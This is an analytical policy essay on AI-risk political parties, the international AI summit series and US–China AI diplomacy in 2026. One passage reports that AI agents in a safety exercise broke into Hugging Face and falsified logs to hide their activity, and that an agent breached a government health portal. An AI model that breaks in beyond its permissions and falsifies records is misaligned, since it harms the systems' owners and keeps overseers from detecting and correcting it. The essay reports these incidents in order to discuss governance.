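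Something like this probably explains Oliver's low figure. Barr, also a Libertarian, spent three times as much as Oliver for a slightly smaller share, so much of the vote seems to come from the party's name and place on the ballot, which a new party would lack. Johnson's two campaigns give a rough idea of what extra votes cost. He spent $10.2 million more in 2016 than in 2012, and his share of the vote was 2.3 points higher, or about $4.4 million per extra point. That figure may be misleading, because more popular candidates also raise more money and Johnson faced different opponents in the two elections.

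No third-party candidate in Kuperman's data got more than 3.28 percent of the vote, and only three got more than 1 percent. An estimate for 5 or 10 percent is therefore an extrapolation from smaller vote shares. Major-party campaigns can't supply the missing data, because those parties start with tens of millions of loyal voters.

Kuperman allows for diminishing returns, suggesting that campaigns get less for each dollar as they grow. He finds that total spending statistically explains about 69 percent of the variation in spending per percentage point of the vote (R² = 0.6875). Much of that relationship comes from the arithmetic. Every Democratic and Republican candidate in the data won between 45 and 53 percent, so dividing their spending by vote share hardly changes their order, and the R² would be high even if money had no effect on votes.

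The data also leave out the campaigns that best support his strategy. Perot ran in the 1990s, before the period the data cover, and Kennedy is missing from the 2024 candidates. Kuperman writes that even a 10 percent chance of winning concessions from a major nominee could be worth billions of dollars in safety funding. That may be true, but he gives no evidence that $90 million would buy a 10 percent chance.

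Money may not be the main constraint. McHugh reports in *Leading AI safety advocate likely to run for president* that some AI safety advocates describe themselves as "not capital constrained". Kuperman sensibly suggests starting with signatures for a place on the ballot, which would cheaply test whether enough people want the party, though not whether they would vote for it.

### Parties without borders

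Venzon founded Volt Europa, a party that organises across countries, in 2017 with Colombe Cahen-Salvador and Damian Boeselager, in response to Britain's decision to leave the European Union. Venzon writes in *We Need an Avantgarde to Defend the Future* that Volt now has members in the European Parliament and several national parliaments. Volt shows that a party can win seats in more than one country, but it had a parliament above the national level to run for, and no such parliament exists for the world.

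Venzon and Cahen-Salvador left Volt after the 2019 European elections and started Atlas, a global campaigning movement, in 2020. Atlas (2023) announced that it would become the first global political party, with 24,000 members in 134 countries, and planned a first assembly in Nairobi and online for September 2024. Members met for a 48-hour summit in July of that year and approved a programme, the Survival Bill. AI was then a small part of the programme. Atlas' *When far-right parties gain power in Italy and Germany* lists the threats it addressed as climate change, poverty, pandemics, dictatorships, wars and "unregulated technologies".

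The summit also set electoral goals. Groups in Australia, Brazil, Germany, India, Italy and Kenya were to become parties by the end of 2024, according to Atlas' *We are now ready to contest elections* (2024). There is no sign that any of them has stood in an election. The movement's news from October and November 2025 mentions no parliamentary candidates. It is mostly about the United Nations, and includes a formal complaint about how the UN chooses its leader.

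Atlas later made AI a larger part of its programme. Its members approved three policies on 11 May of either 2025 or 2026 (the announcement gives no year, but it amends the July 2024 programme). They call for an immediate pause on developing superintelligence, with a worldwide verification system and a permanent ban on using AI to improve other AI. The United Nations would gain a regulatory agency, a joint research body and a tribunal to settle disputes. An international tax on very large AI profits would fund a "Universal AI Dividend".

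This is much closer to a global agreement than anything in Kuperman's platform, but Atlas had no government to carry it out. It chose to pursue the office of UN Secretary-General, and Cahen-Salvador began campaigning for the post in March 2024. Only member states can nominate candidates, according to the United Nations' *Selection and Appointment of the Next Secretary-General*. In late July 2026 she wrote in her newsletter, The Unity Chronicles, "I wasn't endorsed by a state", and promised to press the official candidates to adopt the programme. Republic World's *Process To Elect the 10th UN Secretary-General on* (2026) lists eleven nominees up to November, and she is not one of them.

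Her own account suggests that the campaign had not changed the other candidates' positions on AI. After watching six of them in a public debate, she wrote that none would call for pausing superintelligence until the world agrees on rules. A nominee who did would also need the Security Council's recommendation, which requires at least nine of its 15 members in favour and no objection from any of the five permanent members, according to Infokava's *UN Security Council fails for 10th time to pick Guterres successor*. The United States and China are permanent members, so either could block a candidate who wanted to make it pause. At the start of December, the council had still not agreed on anyone after ten informal votes.

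Atlas also has not grown much. In 2026 Venzon described it as "a global progressive network" with 25,000 members in 130 countries, almost the same numbers as in 2023. That is an average of about 190 members per country, too few to run a national campaign in most places. The term "network" is more modest than "party" and, on the available evidence, more accurate.

In the same year, Venzon called for a new party in *We Built Green Parties to protect the Environment*. Industrialisation led to labour parties and environmental damage led to Green parties, he argues, but AI has produced no comparable political force. He blames politicians who either do not understand the technology or fear it, because automated and transparent government would leave them fewer favours to hand out. He offers no evidence for the second motive. His movement would protect people who lose their jobs, tax the gains from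 AI and bring the companies that control it under democratic authority. He says it should not try to stop change, and the risk that superintelligence escapes human control plays little part in his argument. His party would therefore appeal to more people than one built on catastrophic risk, but it might win without asking for the pause that Atlas members voted for.

Timing is also a problem for Venzon. He warns that within a year "the most important choices will already have been made", but he leaves open how and when his ideas will become a programme that people can vote for, and the strategy that Atlas adopted in 2024 covers 15 years.

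### The search for a party on the ballot

Venzon says that the movement he wants does not yet exist. The closest is probably RegleraAI.nu, a Swedish group whose name means "regulate AI now". It calls itself a single-issue party and campaigned before Sweden's parliamentary election on 13 September 2026. Its founder, Axel Wennström, is an AI safety engineer in San Francisco. He leads it with Olle Häggström, a professor of mathematical statistics, and Hugo Eberhard, an algorithm developer who once won the International Mathematical Olympiad.

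The group accepts that Sweden cannot stop the race by itself. It wants the Swedish government to press the United States and China for an agreement that bans the development of superintelligence, and to invite other countries to talks, on its own or through the European Union. It also wants a Swedish AI safety institute to test new models.

RegleraAI.nu asked volunteers to help hand out its ballot papers, but it is unclear whether it registered for the election or how many votes it received. Sweden does not count votes for unregistered parties. A record 165 parties registered for the Riksdag vote, including the Naturist Party and the Evil Chicken Party, according to 8 Sidor's *Många partier att rösta på* (2026). A place on the ballot is therefore easy to get in Sweden and is weak evidence of support. As of December 2026, no party founded mainly on AI risk is known to have won a seat in a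 national parliament, and none has a confirmed result in a national election.

Häggström did get the subject into the campaign. In August he raised the question of a pause on a Swedish public radio programme about the election, according to *Då är loppet redan kört* (Heath, 2026). Two weeks later the programme asked Erik Slottner, the minister responsible for digital policy, about researchers who see AI as a threat to human existence within the next parliamentary term. Slottner disagreed with them. If they were right, he said, "then the race is already over", and it would be naive to think that one Swedish minister could influence China's government. Heath, who took part in one of the programmes, noticed that the politicians had less to say whenever the discussion reached problems specific to AI.

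This was a small success at raising the issue, but it produced no promise to act. The party may not deserve the credit, because Häggström already spoke publicly about the subject and had signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause. Slottner's answer also shows how little an AI party in a small country could achieve even if it persuaded a minister.

Parties that use AI, such as Team Mirai, or put a chatbot in charge are different from parties devoted to AI risk. In Denmark, artists founded the Synthetic Party in 2022 with a chatbot as its leader. A Swedish counterpart has a chatbot that imitates the late prime minister Olof Palme, and its creators seem unsure whether it is art or politics, according to Flamman's *AI-parti ställer upp i valet*. These projects raise questions about AI and democracy, but they don't show whether people would vote to limit AI's risks.

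### Why not use an existing party?

Many voters worry about AI, but very few care only about AI. Kuperman cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 58 percent of Americans agreed that AI could put the future of humankind at risk. Agreeing with a statement requires no sacrifice, whereas voting for a new party means giving up a say in the contest between the larger ones. Gage reports better evidence that the subject affects votes, an exit poll from the 2026 midterms in which 56 percent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. But the question also covered people who were angry about a data centre near their homes.

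If enough people care about AI to sustain a new party, an existing party has good reason to compete for them. Kuperman answers that an outsider who cares mainly about AI would do better in a third party, because primaries, the elections in which American parties choose their candidates, favour people who please a party's most committed supporters and its powerful insiders. Oliver, for instance, would have had no success as a Republican, but he gained some attention as a Libertarian. Kuperman also expects party elites to resist an organised attempt to take over their party from within.

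Oliver is a weak example, since the attention brought him only 0.42 percent of the vote. Some of the movement's donors are nonetheless urging Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who helped build the movement's political organisations, to run for president, according to McHugh. Carson hasn't served in Congress since 2005, and one person familiar with his plans called the attempt a "keyhole shot". If he runs, his result will be a better test of the claim about primaries than any current evidence.

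The Democratic Party has begun to take up AI regulation without an AI party to push it, as critics of a separate party would predict. Riccardi reports in *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda before 2028* that a growing number of the party's leaders see the issue as a useful contrast with Trump.

A commenter on Kuperman's post warned that once one party takes up a cause, the other may oppose it for that reason alone, as happened with environmental policy. Kuperman replied that he would rather have one party in favour and one against than have both ignore the issue. That is reasonable for domestic law, since a single party can sometimes pass a bill, but in practice the Senate majority needed for a treaty requires votes from both parties. The parties are not yet completely divided, since some Republicans, notably Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, have distanced themselves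 from Trump's position.

An established party is also likely to adopt the popular parts of the cause first. Limits on data centres and help for displaced workers win votes, while a verified pause with China would require sacrifices from voters for a benefit they may never notice. A separate party could keep demanding the pause after the Democrats had settled for less. But it would also have to stay broad enough to win votes, and Kuperman himself retreated to a party that spends at most a quarter of its time on AI, which shows how hard it would be to do both.

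## The case for recurring AI summits

A government whose voters want limits on AI still has to reach agreement with other governments, and the AI summits give it a regular occasion to try. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet et al., 2025) makes the fullest case for holding them. The memo was written for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University, and appeared a week before the Paris summit. Its thirty authors include Chinese scholars, two Google DeepMind employees, and Henry de Zoete, who led the British government's work on AI at the time of the Bletchley summit. They know the series well, but some of them are assessing their own work.

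### Deadlines and repeated promises

A summit sets a deadline for hard decisions that officials could otherwise put off for years. A head of government who has invited the world's press wants something to announce, and negotiators can use that to obtain promises. They can also make a promise due at the next summit. At the Seoul summit, AI companies promised that nine months later, in Paris, they would present their plans for managing severe risks. Velasco and colleagues credit the regular summits with turning general discussion into firm commitments. They also claim, plausibly but without evidence, that the summits strengthened the safety teams inside AI companies.

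A small membership should make talks quicker. The Bletchley summit brought together 28 countries and the European Union, while the United Nations has 193 members. In *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit* (Centre for the Governance of AI, January 2025), Dennis, Clifford and colleagues suggest that the summit series may have saved years compared with building an ordinary international institution. They think the UN is good at dialogue but poorly suited to detailed technical agreements between major powers. China does not accept the G7 or the OECD, two groups of mostly rich democracies, as legitimate places to settle global rules. The summits included both the United States and China from the start, along with the companies that build AI. The new dialogue between Washington and Beijing has since reduced this advantage.

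Repetition also changes what a country gains by cheating. Suppose two countries play the earlier prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, with a 50 percent chance that the game continues after each period. In each period, both get 4 if they both pause and 2 if they both race, while a country that races alone gets 5. If both keep their promise to pause, each can expect 8 in total (4 + 2 + 1 and so on). If one cheats and its rival finds out at the next summit and races from then on, the cheater gets 5 at first and can expect 2 more, for a total of 7, so keeping the promise is better. But if the cheating stays hidden for one more period, the cheater can expect 8.5, so cheating is better.

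Regular meetings can therefore help countries keep a promise, if someone can check what each country has done since the last meeting. This reasoning fails if a country could win outright by racing secretly between two meetings, because it would then no longer need its rival's cooperation.

### Four summits

| Summit | Countries taking part | The United States and China | Months since the previous summit |
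|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 | Both signed the declaration | – |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 28 | China attended but did not sign | 6 |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 90 invited | The United States attended but did not sign | 9 |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 100 | Both signed | 12 |

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, called the first summit to draw attention to the safety risks of rapidly advancing AI. In the Bletchley Declaration, all the governments present acknowledged "particular safety risks" at "the frontier of AI" and said they would develop risk-based policies. The next day, a smaller group of leaders agreed on a separate statement about safety testing. The summit also launched an international scientific report on advanced AI, chaired by the Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio.

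South Korea and Britain organised the second summit together. Ministers met in Seoul and a smaller group of leaders joined by video. Sixteen companies, including the Chinese company Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish safety frameworks, define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and hold back any model that exceeded it.

China's government attended the Seoul summit but did not sign the Seoul Declaration. Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* (2024) says the reason is unclear, but suggests that Beijing may have been reluctant to endorse rules it saw as centred on the West. It also suggests that Beijing may have let Zhipu sign the company promises to see what would follow. If so, those promises gave China a way to take part in the summit without signing its declaration.

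France widened the agenda to five subjects: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. Safety became part of the work on trust. Vice President JD Vance defended American leadership in AI in his speech. Neither the United States nor Britain, which had started the series, signed the final statement.

Shortly before the Paris summit, Dennis and colleagues set three criteria for its success. It should secure the future of the series, attract senior representatives of the United States and China, and show progress on earlier promises. Paris partly met the first criterion, because India offered to host the next summit, but governments did not agree on a lasting schedule or a formal way to choose hosts. It did worse on the other two. The United States sent its vice president, but he did not come to renew its earlier commitments. Progress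 on earlier promises was uneven, since several companies had still not published their promised frameworks a year later.

The New Delhi summit was far larger. India opened it to 300,000 people, according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), which describes it as more of a trade show than a policy conference. India released the declaration on 21 February with 88 endorsers, including the United States and China (Nolan, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined by 24 February, bringing the total to 91 (IANS, *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, 2026). The total includes international organisations such as the European Union. Russia and Ukraine both signed, as did Iran and Israel.

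### From severe risk to adoption

The Bletchley declaration was about safety. The Seoul declaration added innovation and inclusion, but it was much more specific about safety and included an agreement to create or expand AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. Brookings warned after Seoul that the success of the series would depend on keeping that focus on safety.

The AI Impact Summit's New Delhi declaration (2026) does not contain the words "risk" or "safety". Its seven themes are skills, access for disadvantaged people, trustworthy systems, energy efficiency, science, the sharing of AI resources, and economic growth. A short passage on secure and trusted AI describes security and voluntary industry measures as important. The word "voluntary" appears ten times. The signatories usually "take note" of the specific projects mentioned in the text without promising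 to do anything.

Companies' promises moved in the same direction. In New Delhi they agreed to publish anonymised information about how people use their systems and to test those systems in more languages and cultures. Both promises could be useful, but neither would stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, calls this a retreat from the Seoul commitments. Meanwhile, the heads of AI companies were describing faster progress. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the summit that early forms of superintelligence might be a couple of years away.

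Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that delegates at the summit had discussed loss of control and other severe risks in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of this reached the official outcome. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, however, considered it a good sign that companies had made any commitments at all, and hoped this would begin a process leading to binding agreements.

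Defenders of the wider agenda argue that it brought in more countries. Most governments have no leading AI company to restrain, and many worry more about missing the benefits of AI than about superintelligence. Brookings sees the wider agenda as a response to that concern. It also thinks that by signing, the US may have shown some openness to voluntary cooperation, although Michael Kratsios, who led the US delegation, told the summit that his government "totally" rejects global governance of AI. Dennis and colleagues had expected a wider agenda to attract rising powers such as India, but warned that it could weaken the work on safety.

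A wider agenda probably attracted more countries, but it does not explain the choices of the United States and China, the two that matter most. Both signed a declaration on severe risk at Bletchley, a small meeting with a narrow agenda. The United States refused to sign in Paris despite the broad agenda there, then signed a text in New Delhi that required nothing of it. The undemanding wording therefore explains why it signed again better than the range of subjects does.

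Continuing the summit series may still have been worthwhile. Because both governments already attend, they can use the summits to discuss severe risk when they are ready, without negotiating a new forum. After the incidents and calls for restraint in the summer and autumn of 2026, such a discussion is more likely than it was in February.

### Oxford's plan for a more formal series

Before the Paris summit, Velasco and colleagues saw that the series could lose its focus. Each host chooses the guests and the agenda, so the subject tends to follow the host's priorities. They proposed dividing every summit into two tracks. Track 1 would deal only with the most advanced AI. Its members might be the European Union and fifteen countries, including the United States, China, Britain, France and India, with leading AI companies as observers. Track 2 would be open to many more countries and would cover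 the use of AI in the public interest.

The division is a compromise between speed and legitimacy. A small group can agree on more, but it draws complaints that a few rich countries are deciding for everyone else. A universal meeting avoids those complaints but tends to produce weaker texts. The memo advises governments to concentrate their political declarations on Track 1, so that a country interested mainly in jobs or language tools would not have to approve the wording on severe risk and could not weaken it.

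The memo's other proposals concern the way the series runs.

| Subject | Proposal | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts | Regions take turns, Track 1 members bid, and the group chooses two years ahead | The host has enough money and time to prepare |
| Staff | A small permanent team works with the host's own officials | Somebody keeps records and follows up promises, without a large bureaucracy |
| Agenda | A Track 1 committee keeps a plan for several years, and the host sets the agenda for Track 2 | Advanced AI stays on the agenda when the host changes |
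| Frequency | A summit every year, with a technical meeting in between | Leaders have time to prepare, and officials can respond to new developments |
| Other bodies | Regular contact with the UN and the network of AI safety institutes | The series gains legitimacy and technical knowledge |

Velasco and colleagues do not recommend a full international organisation at this stage. Leaders put effort into a summit partly because they can shape it, and strict rules could take away that motive. Where a permanent staff is based also matters. If it were based at the OECD, for example, the summits could lose China's trust, because China is not a member.

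The summit series was still informal a year later. It had no official procedure for choosing the next host, and the decision fell to India as the current host, according to UVEK and EDA's *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026), a set of cabinet papers from two Swiss ministries. Other countries also wanted to host. Switzerland lobbied India for months, helped to lead its working groups, and budgeted 130,000 francs for its campaign, including a stand at the New Delhi exhibition. India confirmed Switzerland as the next host during its own summit, sixteen months before the Geneva meeting.

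Oxford's rules would have given Switzerland more notice but might have excluded it. Only Track 1 members could bid, and the memo's provisional list includes the United Arab Emirates, which will host in 2028, but not Switzerland. This is a drawback of the proposal, since the memo says neutral venues help bring in the major AI powers.

The time between summits has also grown, from six months before Seoul to sixteen before Geneva. Dennis and colleagues thought six to nine months might suit the speed of AI progress, but recognised that senior politicians could hardly meet that often. A technical meeting halfway between summits would reduce the problem. Without one, a company that made a promise in New Delhi will face no further meeting until the next summit in mid-2027, when the models it had in mind may be out of date.

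### The plan for Geneva

Switzerland will hold the fifth summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, next to AI for Good, an annual conference run by the UN's telecommunications agency (NDTV, *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda*, 2026). The theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The government's two priorities are prosperity for all and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI" (Swiss Federal Council, *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026). It appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to lead the preparations. The second priority includes the word "safe", which the New Delhi declaration did not use, but safe use can mean reliable products as easily as limits on superintelligence.

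The government plans a meeting of ministers, mainly because hosting heads of government would add several million francs in security and protocol costs. It now expects to spend about 6 million francs. UVEK and EDA put Britain's spending on Bletchley at about 43 million francs and France's on Paris at 13 million euros, not counting security. They accept that a meeting of leaders would attract more attention, but point out that Seoul was also a meeting of ministers.

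Seoul is a reasonable precedent because it produced the most demanding company promises of the series. However, leaders joined that summit by video, and companies made most of the promises. Ministers can approve a text that officials have prepared, but they are less likely to commit the United States or China to a pause, because Trump and Xi would want to make that decision themselves.

The detailed budget also suggests modest ambitions. A draft from December 2025 allocates 375,000 francs to lunches and coffee for about 2,200 people, and 85,000 francs to meetings of about five working groups, which are to prepare declarations or agreements before the summit. The budget excludes officials' time, so these figures understate the work on substance, but they leave little money for outside experts or long negotiations. The Swiss ministries also want the summit to promote the country's AI industry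 and to defend Geneva's position as a home for international organisations, while the UN's headquarters is trying to move digital policy to New York.

Albert Rösti, the minister in charge, wants a joint declaration that governments would develop further in the United Arab Emirates in 2028, according to Blick (2026). Supporters of recurring summits expect them to work this way, because the second host could ask what had happened since the first text. The declaration's content may still be weak, because Rösti prefers to let companies set most of their own standards for trustworthy AI and worries that too much regulation would keep them away from Switzerland. His government now supports a parliamentary motion for a more ambitious summit, according to a November column in Inside IT's *Parldigi direkt*, but that support does not yet establish what other governments would have to sign.

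### The United Nations and other forums

The UN now has its own regular meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which grew out of a 2024 agreement on digital policy. The first, in Geneva in July 2026, attracted several thousand people from more than 170 countries, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance*. The UN has also created a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve as individuals and summarise AI research for governments each year without recommending policies.

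Whether the Dialogue duplicates the summits depends on what the summits discuss. A gathering of 170 countries cannot easily do the work of a small meeting on severe risk attended by the leading companies. But a large summit on access, skills and growth does much the same work as the UN, with fewer members. IAPS notes that much of the New Delhi declaration drew on the language of earlier UN resolutions. The series therefore came closest to duplicating the UN when it moved away from its original subject. If Geneva produces a similar declaration, poorer countries will have good reason to prefer the UN, where they do not need an invitation.

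The scientific panel overlaps more directly with the International AI Safety Report, which began at Bletchley and which Bengio still leads. Both summarise research for governments. The Safety Report concentrates on general-purpose AI, its dangers and how to reduce them, while the UN panel also covers the benefits of AI and its wider effects on society. Some overlap is useful because governments that distrust one body may accept the same finding from the other. But the two reports would be harder to use if they disagreed about a danger without explaining why.

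Leaders have also begun to discuss severe risk outside the UN and the summits. On 9 November 2026, President Macron of France held a remote meeting with several governments and seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Libnanews' *Sicurezza internazionale dell’AI* (2026). The participants called for independent evaluations that cover misuse and loss of control, and the companies committed to disclosing known risks and providing ways to shut down their models. The French announcement included no timetable or penalties. Even so, the text is closer to those of Bletchley and Seoul than anything the New Delhi summit adopted, and its signers agreed to it before the Geneva summit.

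Britain wants to make AI a leading subject of its G20 presidency in 2027. Four days after Macron's meeting, António Costa, the president of the European Council, named the G7, the G20 and the UN as places where the EU could press for safeguards on advanced AI, according to InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI* (2026). The G20 is the most serious competitor to the summits because it is small, its leaders meet every year, and its members include both the United States and China. It does not normally include AI companies in its talks, but Macron's meeting shows that a host can bring them in.

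## The case that crises and great powers decide

A better forum will achieve little if the governments that matter do not want an agreement. Sceptics think that Washington and Beijing will decide for their own reasons, probably after something has gone badly wrong, and that software, parties and summits will have little influence. Chatham House, a foreign policy think tank in London, argues in its 2026 work on AI crises that structural barriers make early agreement unlikely. Durable rules may come only after a crisis, when doing nothing is clearly worse for politicians than cooperating.

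### Why Washington and Beijing resist

According to Chatham House, the United States has no incentive to limit its AI companies through an international agreement, because it can regulate them at home. It currently prefers not to regulate them at all. China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to its training methods or to a model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Both countries also hope that superintelligence will bring an advantage the other could never match.

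China's objection is easy to understand, since anyone who copies the weights has copied the model. The argument about the United States is weaker, because an American law does not bind Chinese companies. A US government that feared Chinese systems would have a reason to want a treaty. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describes some Chinese models as dangerous but thinks the best defence is for American laboratories to keep their lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The United States may therefore resist a treaty more because it expects to stay ahead than because it has nothing to gain.

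Other governments and institutions can do little to change this. Countries without leading AI companies worry about losing access to American or Chinese technology, so they are less willing to adopt strict rules. The UN works by consensus, so members tend to weaken a text until the least willing one accepts it. Regulators also have far less money and information than the companies. Britain promised its AI safety institute £100 million over two years, which Chatham House says is less than major private laboratories spend in a week.

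American conduct at the New Delhi summit fits this account. The American delegate Michael Kratsios said there, "We totally reject global governance of AI," but his government endorsed the summit's undemanding declaration. Seven months later the United States made a deal with China alone, which rejecting global governance does not rule out.

The sceptics' argument can be put as a comparison between the downsides of an agreement and the downsides of doing nothing. Suppose a government rates the first at 10, counting effort, exposed secrets and lost advantage, and the second at 3. Better software or a well-run summit might cut the downsides of an agreement to 8, but the government would still do nothing. A crisis that raised the downsides of doing nothing to 15 would lead to an agreement with or without that help. But if a smaller crisis raised them to 9, the government would agree only if earlier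 work had already cut the downsides of an agreement to 8. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why the value of earlier work depends partly on how large the next crisis is.

### From the July attack to the September agreements

In July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents ran on OpenAI's models and were taking part in a safety exercise. They falsified logs to hide their activity. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

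On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the essay behind the two companies' promises about outside evaluators. The essay also called for global cooperation.

Eight days later, Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan. Stanciuc reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) that the proposal left out chip export controls, one of the main disputes between the two countries. Xi began a state visit to the United States three days after the meeting. During the visit, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to create a separate channel for incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The White House gave no starting date for the channel. InfoCom pointed out in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας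 για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) that the White House also didn't specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to share.

On 29 September, Trump and executives from six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. It is voluntary and unenforceable in court.

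This order of events fits the sceptics' case, but it does not prove that the attack caused the rest. The dialogue's planned subjects are better evidence. Bessent said it could cover responses to autonomous agents that nobody can control, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. He also mentioned the risk that terrorists and other non-state groups could gain cyber or biological weapons, a worry that does not depend on the July attack.

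Improving relations between the two countries are another possible explanation. Trump and Xi had already met in Beijing in May, and officials held their September talks on AI as part of wider trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Most likely, the summer's incidents made AI risk a more pressing subject and the visit set a deadline for acting on it.

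### What summits, parties and software contributed

No AI party or coordination software is known to have contributed to any of these steps. Amodei wrote as the head of a company, the accord came from the White House, and the channel came from trade negotiators. The channel supports one argument for summits, that a leaders' meeting forces officials to finish their work, but the meeting in this case was a state visit, not part of the AI summit series.

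The summits may have contributed indirectly. Their work on safety testing and AI safety institutes probably made outside testing more familiar before Amodei proposed it, though there is no direct evidence that he took the idea from the summits. The institutes could also help run the incident channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the channel would need technical staff, who could work through existing safety institutions.

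Unofficial contacts may also have an influence. Yuyuan Tantian, a Chinese state media account, previewed the November talks in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The preview draws on conversations with a leading participant in "track two" meetings, where American and Chinese experts talk without representing their governments. It proposes that the two governments agree on what counts as a major risk, decide which incidents to report and how quickly, and let more countries be heard. The preview shows that some of these experts were involved in the debate, but not that they influenced either government.

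The evidence of 2026 therefore supports the claim that great powers decide, but it gives less support to the claim that they need a crisis first. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes. No AI disaster had forced them to. The understanding was narrow and neither side had to accept inspections, which probably made it easier to reach.

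### What the autumn meetings produced

The two governments had planned another exchange on AI by November. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the dialogue to cover how to test advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Both sides then confirmed a meeting for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published on 24 November, still described the talks as due that month. It is unclear whether they took place.

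The incident channel also needs a lot of work before anyone can use it. Triolo said that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. He thought an agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country would be a likely trigger, which would cover the July attack on Hugging Face. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face attack might not have met that standard. A low threshold would give each side more warning, but it would also oblige companies and governments to admit embarrassing failures to a rival more often.

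Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies. Bessent afterwards announced an understanding on military AI, which, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, appears in no written statement from the talks. The understanding would cover more than the 2024 promise on nuclear weapons, but the US government has not explained how much human involvement it requires. A commander might have to approve each strike, or only the operation as a whole.

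On 20 November, Trump went further and told reporters that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but he did not say what these would be, when negotiations would begin or how the rules would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). A day earlier, he had told the Shenzhen summit that he opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI. The two statements are consistent if he objects to rules made by many countries but would accept limits agreed with Xi. A growing number of technology outages in the United States, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director, may also have influenced him.

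The other results from Shenzhen had little to do with AI. The Pacific leaders adopted a joint outlook and three documents on trade, connectivity and innovation. Trump, Xi and President Putin of Russia issued a declaration promising talks on reducing nuclear risks. *APEC Summit* (2026), a summary by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, lists no AI commitment in any of these texts.

The two countries continued to compete throughout. Three days before Trump and Xi met, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, had suggested after the September summit that its limited results might be close to the most the two countries could achieve given their relationship. He thought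 China was behind in AI but close enough to believe it could catch up. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

So far, none of the promises from these meetings is known to have changed what an AI company or a military does. The crisis argument has a similar problem, because the July attack has not led to the durable rules that Chatham House thinks a crisis might bring. Sceptics can answer that the attack was too small, and they may be right. But unless they say in advance how large a crisis has to be, they could explain away any weak agreement in the same way.

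### Preparing for a crisis

In its later recommendations, Chatham House argues that crises seldom produce new ways of governing and more often lead governments to use what already exists. People who want strict rules should therefore prepare them early instead of waiting for a disaster. They could draft a treaty that settles scope, main duties and enforcement in outline and leaves the hardest disputes for later. The draft should come in separate parts, so that governments can adopt the ones that fit the crisis.

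Chatham House's example is a 2016 amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. American officials had fully drafted a plan to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of industrial gases, years before other governments were ready to accept it. Once they were ready, the existing draft made agreement faster. This is good evidence that drafting early can save time, but weaker evidence about the role of crises, because the think tank attributes the breakthrough to political alignment rather than a disaster.

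Governments could also agree on red lines, meaning risks or events they consider unacceptable, and on what happens when someone crosses one. For example, they might decide that if an AI agent breaks into a foreign hospital's network, its developer must stop the model, the developer's government must notify the other country within a day, and technical experts from both countries must examine the logs. During an emergency, they would still have to decide whether the line had been crossed, but they would already have agreed on the response.

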